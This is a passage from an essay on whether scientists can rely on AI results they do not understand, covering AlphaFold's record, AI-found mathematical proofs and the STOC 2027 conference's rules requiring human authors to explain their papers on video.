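Biologists use AlphaFold in both contexts. When they study a protein crystal with X-rays, they can use a predicted shape as a first guess to interpret the measurements, and then test the guess against those measurements. But laboratories won't check most of the 200 million predictions this way, and a biologist who relies on an unchecked one is treating it as a finding. Duede cites protein structure prediction as an example of this use, and holds that past success alone is usually not enough justification by the standards of scientific disciplines. In an encyclopedia entry, Beisbart takes the opposite view, that AlphaFold 2's record justifies us in believing that its next prediction will be at least an excellent approximation.

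Beisbart seems to be right about ordinary proteins, because AlphaFold's record includes a blind test, thousands of later structures and a confidence score that researchers have checked against experiments. The same record gives a biologist reason to doubt the prediction for a protein with only five known relatives.

### Proofs that their authors can't explain

In the knot example, mathematicians found the proof themselves, but AI systems now find proofs too. Beisbart's entry mentions AlphaGeometry, which proves theorems in Euclidean geometry, and Deep Think, a version of Google's language model Gemini. In 2025 Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest where school students must prove their answers.

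If a proof found by a network is written in a formal language, a program can check every step against the rules of logic, so nobody has to trust the network. Mathematicians only need to make sure that the checker works and the formal statement expresses what they meant. Such a proof is as certain as anything in science, and anyone can inspect all of it. But a reader could confirm 100,000 steps one at a time without seeing why the theorem is true, just as an engineer can read every weight in AlphaFold without learning its algorithm.

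This has become a practical problem for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The committee for the 2027 conference writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools have made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. It feared a flood of papers, many mediocre, and talks by people who "cannot answer basic questions about their paper". The committee limited each author to five submissions, but STOC's public list still contains 1,665, compared with about 800 submissions to each of the two previous conferences.

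Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to appear in it and explain the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. STOC's call for papers requires all listed authors to be human. They may use AI to write the paper if they disclose it, and to prepare the slides, but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

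STOC can therefore reject a correct proof of an important theorem because the explanation is poor. The committee wants the conference to be a place where researchers learn from one another, not only a collection of true theorems.

A video is a limited test of understanding. According to the philosopher Alison Hills, whose account Beisbart draws on, someone who understands why a thing is so can explain it in their own words and draw the right conclusions about slightly different cases. A recorded talk gives some evidence that an author can explain the work, though the author could have rehearsed an explanation that an AI system wrote. Reviewers can't ask a recording what would happen if one of the theorem's assumptions were dropped, and the audience in Atlanta can ask only after the committee has accepted the paper.
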